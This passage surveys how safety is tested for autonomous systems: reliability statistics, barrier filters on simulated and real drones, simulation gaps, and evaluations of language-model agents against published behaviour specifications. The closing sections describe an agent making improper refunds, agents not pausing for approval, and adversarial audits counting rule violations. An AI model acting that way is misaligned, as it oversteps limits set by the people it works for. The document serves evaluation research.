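By the same arithmetic, a very low tolerable failure rate requires an impractical amount of testing. Aviation authorities commonly require fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Even this strict limit leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to an estimate cited in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

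Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing to that level would take in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so running one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

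Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two apparent shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first bug was fixed to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

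The other shortcut is redundancy, but programs written by separate teams do not fail independently. If they did, and each of three voting programs failed once in a million runs, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous errors than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody. The shaping and filtering layers have the same problem. If the refund agent goes wrong once in 1,000 requests and its check misses one improper refund in 1,000, the combined rate is as low as one in a million only if the requests that confuse the agent are no harder than average for the check.

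Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit through Bayesian statistics, which assigns the unknown failure rate a probability distribution and updates it with evidence. For an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. Such an observer therefore needs to see a billion failure-free hours before the median time to the next failure is a billion hours. An observer who wants a median of a million hours after only a thousand failure-free hours of testing must have believed in roughly that figure before testing began.

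The best-known calculation for road deaths comes from the research organisation RAND. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. This agrees with the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are more common, so a few million miles would be enough to bound their rate.

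These times depend on the size of the fleet. A contributor to a 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Commercial driverless fleets have already driven distances comparable to the 275 million miles. But they drove those miles after people had started using the cars, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked about evidence before release.

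In the same discussion in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) complained that the RAND authors mention neither of the 1993 papers. The argument in those papers still holds up well. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical class of software, but also states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

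Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged their basic message still valid after 20 years, but objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what can be demonstrated. The limit varies with the system, the budget and the evidence available. They also noted that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. With such tests, there is more reason to doubt the simulator and the program that decides whether each outcome was right. The same is true of methods that simulate rare dangerous situations more often than they occur.

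### Adding what people know beforehand

Engineers usually know something about a car's safety before it reaches the road. For example, they may have verified a simple subsystem that brings it to a safe stop. Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor use this knowledge without overstating it.

An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Few people can justify one, and when a test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on which one they chose. Zhao and colleagues' method needs much less prior information. In their example, an assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that a car's fatality rate is at least 100 times lower than that of human drivers. The assessor does not specify how the other 10% is distributed, so the method assigns it in the least favourable way. If testing produces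 no fatalities, the method assigns that 10% to a rate equal to the human one. A car much worse than human drivers would soon have had a fatal crash, so a car that only matches them is the hardest to rule out.

The odds that the car is good therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. A mile without a death is slightly more likely with the good car than with the borderline one, so each one raises the odds a little. The odds reach 19 to 1 after 69 million such miles, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. An assessor who is initially only 10% confident that the car is good starts at 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles.

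So the saving comes entirely from the initial confidence, which itself needs evidence. A verified fallback controller is a good reason for some confidence. But the verification covers only the conditions described in its premises, so it is much less clear whether it could justify 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking how often similar systems, verified to a similar standard, later turned out to be free of safety faults.

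When failures occur, the method requires more miles than the classical one. For a target 20% below the human rate, with 43 deaths on record, it requires 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion for the classical calculation. It also never supports a claim that the system is safer than the engineering goal the assessor started with, however long the system runs without failure.

### When the mix of conditions changes

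All these bounds treat the violation rate as a single number, but an unchanged drone's rate rises with the share of difficult flights, as the earlier example of gusts showed. If a drone goes below its height limit on 0.1% of flights in clear air and 2% of flights in fog, its overall rate is 0.195% (0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2%) in a test town where 5% of flights are in fog, and 0.86% in a harbour town where 40% are.

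A test team can miss this by pooling its flights. Suppose it makes 1,500 flights in the first town, 75 of them in fog, and sees no violations. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the violation rate of 0.2% for all flights together, but 0.21% for the clear flights and 4% for the fog flights when they are analysed separately. For the harbour town, where 40% of flights are in fog, the best bound the team can claim is 0.6 × 0.21% + 0.4 × 4%, or about 1.7%. Confidence also drops to 90%, because each of the two separate bounds has its own 5% chance of being wrong. The cheapest remedy is to make a larger share of test flights in fog than customers would, then weight the results by the proportions expected in use.

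Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, keep a running record of how often a system fails in different conditions. They divide the operational design domain into situations, such as combinations of rain, wind and time of day, and estimate a failure rate and its uncertainty for each. They then calculate an overall rate by weighting these rates by how often each situation occurs. When they applied the method to a camera-based object detector, they found weak spots and gaps in the data that a single pooled rate had hidden.

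Every situation needs its own trials. Three conditions with two values each make eight situations, and bounding the violation rate at 0.1% in each takes about 24,000 flights in total, all without a violation. The trials also have to be divided by the conditions that matter. If the testers overlook battery age, the record will mix flights on old and new batteries, and a fleet whose batteries are wearing out will perform worse than any figure in the record.

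### Margins from past errors

Engineers can also use repeated measurements to set a safety filter's margin. Conformal prediction does this without assuming any particular shape for the distribution of errors. For a margin that covers the next error with 95% probability, the steps are:

1. Record 99 errors, each the difference between a predicted height and the actual one.
2. Sort them from smallest to largest.
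3. Use the 95th as the margin.

The next error will bring the total to 100. If it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, and so within the margin.

That condition is called exchangeability, and it means that every ordering of the errors, including the new one, is equally probable. Independent errors measured under unchanging conditions satisfy it, but 99 measurements in calm air followed by one on a windy day do not. The filter can also violate it, because the margin influences the commands, which determine where the drone flies, and the model's errors depend on where it flies. Kushwaha and Biron found that margins calibrated on one controller's flights covered far fewer errors when a different controller was flying.

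The 95% also applies to only one step, and a flight has many. If the team adds up the risks of 1,000 steps, each step can contribute at most 0.005% to keep the total within 5%. The team would then need at least 19,999 recorded errors, and with fewer the method returns an infinite margin. Kushwaha and Biron had this problem with their simulated drones, so they test whole flights instead.

Weighted conformal prediction applies when the team knows how the mix of conditions has changed. If fog goes from 5% to 40% of flights, each recorded fog error counts 8 times as much as before and each clear-air error about 0.63 times, and the team takes the margin from the reweighted errors. This works if fog errors are still distributed as they were in the records. It can't account for weather that is absent from the records.

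Adaptive conformal prediction needs no knowledge of the new mix, because it adjusts the margin during operation. In one common version, the filter lowers the margin by half a centimetre whenever an error stays within it and raises it by 9.5 centimetres whenever an error exceeds it. These changes balance when 1 error in 20 exceeds the margin, so the guarantee applies only to the long-run average. A drone can meet it even if nearly all of its excess errors occur in one storm, when they are most likely to cause a violation.

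### Looking at the evidence as it arrives

Operators like to watch results as they come in and stop once they have enough evidence. With an ordinary test, this raises the chance of a false pass, since each look is another chance to pass by luck. E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a running score of the evidence against a pessimistic hypothesis, built so that its expected value never exceeds 1 if the hypothesis is true.

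Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026) give a simple example in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*. The pessimistic hypothesis is that a robot gets closer to an obstacle than predicted on at least 10% of steps. The score starts at 1. Each good step multiplies it by 1.05 and each bad step by 0.55. If the probability of a bad step is exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the score does not tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The operator can therefore check the score after every step and reject the hypothesis as soon as it reaches 20.

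A run of 62 good steps is enough, because 1.05^62 is just above 20. A fixed test of the same hypothesis needs only 29 clean trials, so being free to look at the results during the test requires a longer run. A larger factor for good steps shortens it. Multiplying by 1.11 for each good step reaches 20 after 29 of them, but the factor for a bad step must then be zero, so after a single bad step the test can never reach 20. With a factor of 1.05, 13 more good steps make up for a bad one.

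E-values also don't require independent steps or an unchanging controller. The hypothesis only has to be that the risk is at least 10% on every step, given everything that happened before. Trakas and colleagues use this flexibility to shrink a filter's margin while a robot is moving. The robot starts with a large margin that engineers have already validated, tests several smaller ones in parallel, and switches to the smallest that has passed.

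A pass shows that the risk was below the limit at some point in the past. Relying on that result now requires a bound on how much the risk could have grown since then, and the method includes a buffer for this. Someone still has to choose the buffer, and the risk could grow by more than that if the robot moves from dry floor to ice.

### After a software update

When a shop replaces the language model behind its refund agent, or a carmaker releases new driving software, opinions differ on how much evidence the old version's record provides about the new one.

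On the strictest view, no evidence from earlier trials carries over once the system or its environment changes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that testing supports a reliability claim only if it used the same version of the software. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety engineer's reply in the mailing-list discussion, Koopman (2025) warns that every update, which may come weekly, could invalidate earlier experience, as could every change in the environment. Kushwaha and Biron's certificates also lapse with any change to the controller. This reasoning goes back at least to Littlewood and Strigini, who pointed out that a repair can introduce a new fault and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault may be.

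Some engineers would keep the whole record even after the car's learned software changes. They argue that if a simple safety subsystem beneath that software stays the same and catches most failures, the car's overall failure rate might stay roughly constant. Zhao and colleagues accept this argument only as a first approximation, because new software also changes which failures the subsystem has to catch.

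They prefer to calculate how much of the old version's record still counts as evidence for the new one. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million death-free miles that the earlier example required. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed from scratch. It can need more because the old version's calculation started with 90% confidence in its engineering goal, whereas the new version's assumes only that it is probably no worse than the old. If engineers can justify the same 90% for the new version directly, they may do better to assess it from scratch.

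At 80% confidence, the mileage the new version needs falls at first as the old version's clean record grows, then rises. It rises because an extremely long clean record is most probable if the old version was almost perfect, and the new version could easily fall short of that.

A change of surroundings may be easier to reason about, because people can measure weather and traffic. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that has driven through a winter and will now drive through a summer in the same city. Difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and from this they take 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less evidence, because it cannot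 remove the 10% doubt about whether the comparison holds. The argument also works only when conditions become easier, so a summer record would give no comparable help with the following winter. They leave software updates to future work.

The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because at 80% confidence the calculation is hardly more lenient than Koopman's position. It becomes much more lenient only when there is strong evidence that the update did no harm. That evidence is easier to find for a small change to a well-understood part than for a retrained model. When the shop replaces its language model and leaves the refund check alone, earlier tests of the check's rules remain useful because the same program still applies them, but the count of improper refunds per 1,000 requests has to start again.

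## Experiments on filtered controllers under changed conditions

A count of violations shows how often a system broke its limits, but not which layer prevented further violations. Kushwaha and Biron (2026) studied this by comparing learned controllers with and without barrier filters, then changing the operating conditions one at a time.

### Ten tasks and five changes

All their experiments are simulations. Six of the ten tasks are standard control problems that use three systems: a cart balancing a pole, a quadrotor flying in two dimensions, and a quadrotor flying in three dimensions. Each system holds a position in one task and follows a path in another. In two other tasks, a legged body runs under a speed limit, and in the last two, a small robot moves inside a boundary.

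For each task, the team trained five controllers with each of two learning algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), using a different random seed for each controller. These controllers learned with the filter's corrections in place. For comparison, the team trained other controllers without a filter. Some of these received a penalty for every violation, so they had only a shaping layer.

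Each controller for the six control tasks then ran 50 episodes under normal conditions and 20 under each of five changes. The changes were a one-step delay in commands, a constant bias added to commands, a 5% increase in the machine's weight, a 5% decrease in its weight, and a steady downward force equal to 3% of its weight.

When the team removed the filter but kept the rest of the training method, SAC controllers broke a protected limit in 62% of path-following episodes on the cart and 38% on the 2D quadrotor, compared with none with the filter. The filter mattered much less on the 3D quadrotor, where unfiltered controllers broke protected limits in only 1% of path-following episodes.

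The filter also interfered with learning. In 4 of 10 training runs on the cart, the controller learned nothing useful. In one of them, the filter turned 55% of the possible commands into the same executed command, so the learning algorithm could not distinguish good commands from bad ones. Adding a small penalty each time the filter changed a command fixed the problem in all four runs.

### Why the margin stopped covering the errors

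To fit the filter's model, the team recorded flights by an existing trained controller with a little random noise added to its commands. They chose a margin that covered 95% of the model's errors on recordings held back from the fitting. When newly trained controllers flew the 3D path-following task, the margin covered a median of 31% of the errors. The same code still gave 94 to 96% coverage on new flights by the data-collection controller, so the calculation was sound and the drop came from the change of controller.

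The recordings contained too little independent variation in the commands. If a drone's controller always adds thrust when the drone sinks and reduces it when the drone rises, the recordings never show what extra thrust does to a rising drone. A fitting program then cannot separate the effect of the thrust from the effect of the motion that prompted it. In the study, only about 3% of the variation in commands was independent of the machine's state. The fitted 3D model put one motor's effect on vertical speed at four and a half times its true value and gave another motor's effect the wrong sign. The model still predicted well for the commands that the data-collection controller usually issued, but coverage worsened as a new controller's commands moved further from those.

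Much stronger random noise during data collection fixed most of this. Median coverage rose to between 88 and 96% on the four quadrotor tasks, although one 2D controller still had only 18% coverage. On the legged tasks, the medians reached only 64 and 53%, probably because the model cannot represent feet striking the ground.

The team also tried keeping the poor model and recalculating the margin from the new controllers' flights. Coverage recovered, but the margins grew 5 to 13 times larger, and the motors could no longer reliably meet the altitude limits with these margins added. For a delivery company, thousands of recorded flights may therefore be a poor basis for a margin if the same cautious controller flew them all.

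### Limits inside and outside the filter

On the six control tasks, the filtered SAC controllers broke no protected limits in 1,500 normal episodes. The filtered PPO controllers broke a protected limit in 6% of episodes on both 3D quadrotor tasks. Without a filter or a penalty, SAC controllers broke a protected limit in 58% of the cart's path-following episodes.

A filter protects only the limits it has a barrier for. In the 3D path-following task, the only barrier was for the altitude floor. The filtered SAC controllers broke a limit on speed, tilt or rotation on 12.6% of steps, about as often as the unfiltered ones (12.2%). The filtered PPO controllers did so on 23.3% of steps. Controllers trained with a penalty on every limit broke none of them.

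Adding barriers for tilt and heading reduced the share of steps with violations from 12.6% to 8.1%, but an attempt to include forward speed led to violations of protected limits in 21% of episodes. Combining the two layers worked better. The team kept the altitude barrier and added a training penalty for all limits, with a weight that adjusts itself. Violations fell to 0.0% of steps, and the task score dropped by about 4%. For limits that are hard to express as barriers, such a penalty may be the best available option, though it comes without a guarantee.

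Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, found a similar gap in a simulated car. They gave the car faulty orders to skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area, or take a route that would use up its fuel. None of these orders would necessarily cause a collision. In 108 runs per method, filters that checked only driving safety detected none of the faults, and the car completed its mission in 40 to 48% of runs, compared with 44% without any filter. A filter that also predicted whether the car could still finish its mission raised the completion rate to 73% and cut the rate of entering restricted areas from 31 to 15%.

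### Five per cent more weight

The filtered SAC controllers did not violate the protected constraints on any quadrotor task when commands were late or biased, or under the 3% downward force. With 5% more mass, the quadrotor went below the altitude floor in every 3D episode.

To check whether the learned model was causing the failures, Kushwaha and Biron replaced it with the simulator's own equations for a drone of normal weight. Under normal conditions, these equations predict the next step with an error 10 to 1,000 times smaller than the learned model's. Every 3D flight with the heavier drone still failed. They conclude that the added mass and the limited thrust caused the failures.

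The simulated motors can produce only between 90 and 110% of the thrust needed to hover at normal weight. At full thrust, a normal drone can therefore accelerate upwards at 0.98 metres per second squared, but one with 5% more mass can manage only 0.47. If both are sinking at 1 metre per second, the normal drone needs 0.51 metres to stop and the heavier one needs 1.07. The heavier drone also sinks when its controller commands the hover thrust for normal weight. A filter that assumes normal weight underestimates both the sinking and the stopping distance, so it starts correcting too late.

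The thrust limit can't fully explain the failures, though. With margins two to eight times larger, at most 16% of the heavy flights failed, so the motors usually had enough power to save the drone if the filter acted earlier. The replacement equations also assumed the normal mass, so the experiment doesn't show how a filter with the correct mass would have performed.

There were no failures under a 3% load, but every flight failed with 5% more mass. A test programme that stopped at 3% would have found no failures and would not have shown how close the limit was.

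Filtered controllers were not always safer under these changes. With 5% more mass, they failed in every episode on the two 3D tasks, while unfiltered controllers trained with a fixed penalty failed in 65% and 73% of episodes. With 5% less mass, the filtered controllers failed in 26% of episodes when holding a position in 3D, and the penalty-trained ones failed in none.

An actuator can also be strong enough but push in the wrong direction. In one navigation task, the robot runs along a corridor and can push only in the direction it faces, so it must turn before it can move away from a wall. A filter that looks one step ahead cannot plan that turn. The filtered SAC robots were unsafe in 26% of episodes, and enlarging the margin did not help.

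### Certifying the whole closed loop

Because the model's errors depend partly on the margin itself, the team stopped trying to certify the model. They tested each controller and filter together:

1. Fix a list of margins in advance, from eight times the calibrated margin down to zero.
2. Run 300 new episodes with the first margin and count those that break a protected limit.
3. Apply the binomial test. If the result supports a rate of at most 5% of episodes, with 95% confidence, go on to the next margin.
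4. Stop at the first margin that fails, and use the last one that passed.

Of 80 filtered controllers, 68 received a certificate. The other 12 were all PPO controllers on quadrotor tasks. In 200 further episodes each, no certified controller was unsafe more than 4.0% of the time.

On one of the legged tasks, the certified margins cut the average score from 2,546 to 318, largely because the body moved more slowly. On the cart, the largest margin made the limits impossible to satisfy together, so every controller failed at the first step. The team then fixed a second, shorter list before running it on new episodes, which doubles the permitted chance of a wrong certificate for that task.

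A certificate holds only for the tested controller and the mix of starting positions and conditions used in the test. It also covers only the protected limits, so a certified 3D quadrotor may still fly too fast or tilt too far. A ceiling of 5% of episodes with violations is high for many uses, since a delivery service with 1,000 flights a day could have violations on 50 of them and remain within it.

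The test can include changed conditions. When the team drew each episode at random from normal conditions and the five changed ones, 19 of 20 filtered SAC quadrotor controllers passed, some with much larger margins. No margin was enough for the cart, where a one-step delay caused failures with every method.

The 2026 results replace two earlier versions of the study, which Kushwaha and Biron audited and then withdrew in part. The simulator had silently started about a third of the 2D quadrotor episodes and two thirds of the 3D ones outside the permitted angles. The 3D reference path also exceeded the speed limit on 41% of its steps. Kushwaha and Biron no longer stand by a reported 96.8% reduction in quadrotor violations, a claim of zero violations on the cart, or the theorems that relied on calibrated margins. These corrections make the study more believable, but they also show how easily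 a faulty test set-up can produce an impressive number.

### Barrier filters on real robots

Tests on real machines include air currents, worn parts and sensor noise that no one has programmed. AL-Sunni and colleagues flew a palm-sized quadrotor past an obstacle while a fan blew it towards the obstacle. They compared their adaptive filter, which uses a bank of models, with a filter that uses a single fixed model. The drone crossed the safety boundary in six of eight flights with the fixed-model filter and in none of eight with the adaptive filter. By the binomial calculation, eight flights without a crossing show only that the violation rate is probably below about 31% per flight. The comparison between the filters is stronger evidence, because chance would rarely produce so large a difference.

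In another test, the drone carried a weight swinging on a rope, and the team cut the rope in mid-air. The adaptive filter kept the drone safe before and after the cut. The team could not repeat the cut with the fixed model, because the drone had already crossed the boundary with the weight attached. In tests on a miniature racing car, a controller with a fixed model crashed the car on slippery plastic tyres. It also crashed the car on rubber tyres, even though the model had been fitted using that type.

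Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2025), in *ORN-CBF*, trained a neural network in simulation to produce a barrier function from a robot's local map of obstacles. They installed it as a filter on a ground robot that could steer but not slow down. In ten runs with randomly placed obstacles, the robot reached its goal every time. Three planners without the filter succeeded in 20, 40 and 70% of their runs.

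During these runs the barrier value sometimes fell slightly below zero, which in the theory means the robot had left the safe set. The team blames model error and measurement noise. No collision followed, because the team had left a small buffer between the safe set's boundary and the obstacles. These runs therefore include violations if testers count negative barrier values but none if they count collisions, so anyone comparing violation rates needs to know which was counted. The dips are also a useful warning, because they show how much of the buffer the robot uses in ordinary operation.

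Many of these trials relied on external position measurements that a delivery drone would lack. In *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a quadrotor made three flights among nine obstacles with its filter running on board, but cameras around a netted space measured its position 240 times a second. The 38-gram drone in *Neural Barriers* (2026), which flies in fan wind of 7.62 metres per second, relies on a similar system. Such flights test whether a filter copes with wind and weight, but hardly test whether it copes with errors in the measured position.

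### Searching for failures in simulation

Physical tests are slow and break equipment, so engineers do most testing under changed conditions in simulators. In scenario testing, they list the conditions that matter, choose a range for each, run the system on selected combinations and check each run against the specification. For a delivery drone, the list might contain wind speed, gust timing, parcel weight, battery age and direction of approach. Testing five values for each would produce 3,125 combinations.

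*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that passing the hardest test generally does not show that an automated driving system is safe in easier cases. Eight autopilots lacked the consistency this inference requires, and some passed a critical test but failed a less critical one.

Some scenarios are also impossible for any controller. A simulated drone that starts 20 centimetres above its floor and is already sinking fast will fail whatever its software does. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) presents a tool that separates such cases from real system faults. Such a check might have caught the quadrotor episodes that began outside their limits.

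Adaptive stress testing replaces the fixed list with a search for the most likely way to fail. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes it as a method that needs no access to the system's inner workings, and cites its use on a prototype system for avoiding collisions between aircraft. A typical search works like this:

1. At each simulated moment, a search program chooses a disturbance, such as a gust.
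2. The system under test responds, and the simulator moves forward one step.
3. At the end, the program receives a reward if the system failed, and a larger one if the chosen disturbances were likely ones. If the system survived, the reward depends on how close it came to failing.
4. The program repeats this many times and learns to choose sequences that earn more.

Suppose that in each second of a three-second descent, the air is calm with probability 0.9, a moderate gust comes with probability 0.09 and a severe one with probability 0.01. The drone fails if a severe gust follows two calm seconds, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.81%. It also fails after three moderate gusts in a row, which has probability 0.09³, or about 0.07%. The search should return the single late gust because it is the more likely failure, and engineers would fix that weakness first.

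The result is one likely route to failure. To estimate the total probability of failure, engineers can use importance sampling, which simulates rare conditions more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so. Say severe gusts affect 1 flight in 1,000:

1. Simulate 1,000 flights, with severe gusts in half of them.
2. Give each gusty flight a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, its real probability divided by its simulated one. Each calm flight gets 0.999/0.5 = 1.998.
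3. Add up the weights of the flights that failed and divide by 1,000.

If 100 gusty flights fail and no calm ones do, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 1 failure in 5,000 flights. Simulating 1,000 flights with the natural mix of weather would most likely have produced no failures.

The method can give a badly wrong estimate when failures occur where the engineers didn't expect them. A single failed calm flight would add 1.998/1,000 to the estimate, making it eleven times larger. The estimate also depends directly on the assumed frequency of gusts. If gusts actually affect 1 flight in 100, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate, however many flights the team simulates.

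Recent search methods also try to correct for the simulator's errors. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, combine many tests on an easy-to-run stand-in with a few on the target system, which is harder to test. Their program uses scenarios run on both to learn how the stand-in's results differ from the target's. It then picks scenarios that look dangerous after correction and differ from those already tried, runs them on the target, and updates the correction. With the same number of target tests, it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other search methods. In two of the four tasks the target was also a simulation, so only part of this result concerns real machines or real data. The number of failures found also doesn't measure how often violations occur in normal operation, because the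 program deliberately picks scenarios that are likely to fail.

### Whether simulated failures recur on real vehicles

A simulator can miss failures that happen on the road. It can also raise false alarms, which *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) describes as failures that lead engineers to investigate faults in the simulator.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured both kinds of error on a small indoor car. They tested a neural network that steers from camera images and a conventional system that locates obstacles with a laser-based depth sensor. Each system drove matching tracks in four set-ups: pure simulation, a real car moving while receiving simulated sensor data, a real car with virtual objects inserted into its sensor data (called mixed reality), and a fully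 real test.

| System and track | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Real world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system, difficult track | 5 of 5 failed | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Laser system, difficult track | 0 of 8 failed | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 failed | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

On these tracks the simulator's results were wrong for both systems, and for the camera system the errors went in opposite directions in the two rooms. On an easier track neither system failed in any set-up. Mixed reality matched the number of real failures in every case, but it still requires a real car and track.

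The simulated car also travelled 30% farther than the real one with the same throttle. But sensing was the larger problem. When the team gave the laser system the exact positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs on the track where it had failed four times. The tests used few runs and a toy-sized car, so the percentages may not carry over to full-size cars, but the finding that a simulator can hide sensing errors probably does.

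Using several simulators can reduce false alarms. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as genuine only if it occurs in all three of the simulators used. This keeps engineers from investigating failures caused by one simulator's quirks, but it cannot reveal a failure that all three miss, and it may discard a real one that only the most realistic simulator reproduces.

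Developers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) say that whether a simulator is good enough depends on its purpose. One that is adequate for testing route planning may be useless for testing cameras. They also point out that a neural network can behave differently after engineers compress it to fit a vehicle's computer, and a simulation on a workstation would not show that.

Moving to real hardware in stages can expose such differences before deployment. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, prepared a learned controller that points a small satellite's sensor at a target and keeps it at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. They ran thousands of tests in a simple simulation, including adaptive stress tests. They then ran ten tests with the software on the satellite's type of processor,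 and eight more that added a copy of its control board. The processor tests revealed an error in the pointing commands and showed that the commands came too quickly for the satellite to settle between turns.

In orbit, the satellite behaved much as it had in all three kinds of ground test, with pointing differences usually under 5 degrees. The match was far closer than the model car's, perhaps because the controller didn't have to interpret camera images and a satellite's motion is easier to model. But the team made the comparison after the flight, by rerunning the ground tests from the satellite's actual starting position. Nobody knows that position precisely before a flight, so the team expects ground tests to predict trends and rough bounds rather than exact behavior.

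## Experiments on software agents with and without checks on their actions

Kushwaha and Biron separated the two layers of a learned controller by removing the filter. Researchers similarly test a software agent's trained language model alone, then put a check between it and the systems it can change and run the same tasks again. For the refund agent, the tests without a check would show how often it tries to make an improper payment, and the tests with a check would show how many of those payments the check stops and how many proper refunds it blocks.

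### Testing a model against its published rules

Some AI companies publish a behaviour specification, a long document that sets out how their models should act. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its own a constitution. To measure how well a model follows its specification, testers break the document into clauses, write scenarios for each clause, and grade the model's responses. Language models now do much of this work. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an audit of 16 models in which one model wrote the test prompts and another judged the answers.

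*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test, which has 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. In one, the developer tells the model to always reply with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. Any reply other than one haiku fails. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the Model Spec, the conversation and a short note on what compliance means in that case. It scores each reply from 1 to 7 five times, and the reply passes if the median is 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied in 72% of conversations and the much newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The highest score, 89%, went to GPT-5 Thinking, which was also the grader and may have favoured its own answers. The conversations are everyday text exchanges, and the test does not cover users trying to trick the model or agents carrying out tasks.

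A project at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, tested models under harder conditions. An auditing agent held long adversarial conversations with them, built around 205 rules from Anthropic's constitution and 197 from OpenAI's Model Spec. On Anthropic's rules, the violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. On OpenAI's rules, it fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning effort.

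GPT-4o therefore failed 28% of the easy test and 11.7% of the hard one. The rate was probably higher on the easy test because OpenAI's grader requires a nearly ideal reply, while the MATS project counted only confirmed violations. Violation rates from different tests can't be compared, but newer models follow the rules better on both. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the conversations by importance or by how often they come up in real use.

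The 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6 is about four rules out of 205. By the binomial test, that supports a claim of at most 5% for the auditing agent's mix of scenarios.

Some rules have no test. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* gives the example of OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding agent. The report covers actions that destroy data, but does not clearly evaluate whether the agent pauses for clarification or approval when it should. The refund agent needs to pause in this way for refunds above €200.

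### Running the same task several times

An agent that passes a scenario once may fail it on the next run. Much of the evidence on this comes from tau2-bench, a public benchmark in which a simulated customer contacts an airline, a shop or a telephone company. The agent has a written policy and a set of tools that read and change a database. The benchmark scores the agent by comparing the final database with the correct one and, in some tasks, also checking what the agent told the customer.

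Researchers measure consistency by estimating how often k runs of a task would all succeed. If c of n runs succeeded, the estimate is the number of ways to pick k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to pick k from all n. With three successes in four runs, three of the six possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate for k = 2 is 50%.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that an agent built on the small, older model gpt-4o-mini succeeded in 29.6% of runs on the airline tasks, but completed only 8.0% of the tasks in all five runs. If it had the same 29.6% chance of success on every task, it would complete only 0.2% of them five times in a row. The agent evidently completes a few tasks reliably and many others only some of the time.

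Better models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Kang, Yu and Hwang's *POLICYGUIDE* (2026) measured 64% success for GPT 5.4 in single airline runs and 46% over four runs. *Think Before You Act* (2026) reports that an agent built on Claude Opus 5.5 solved 99.1% of the telephone company's tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 74.6% on all three. The higher figure overstates how reliable the agent would be in use, because a customer's request gets only one attempt.

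### Long procedures

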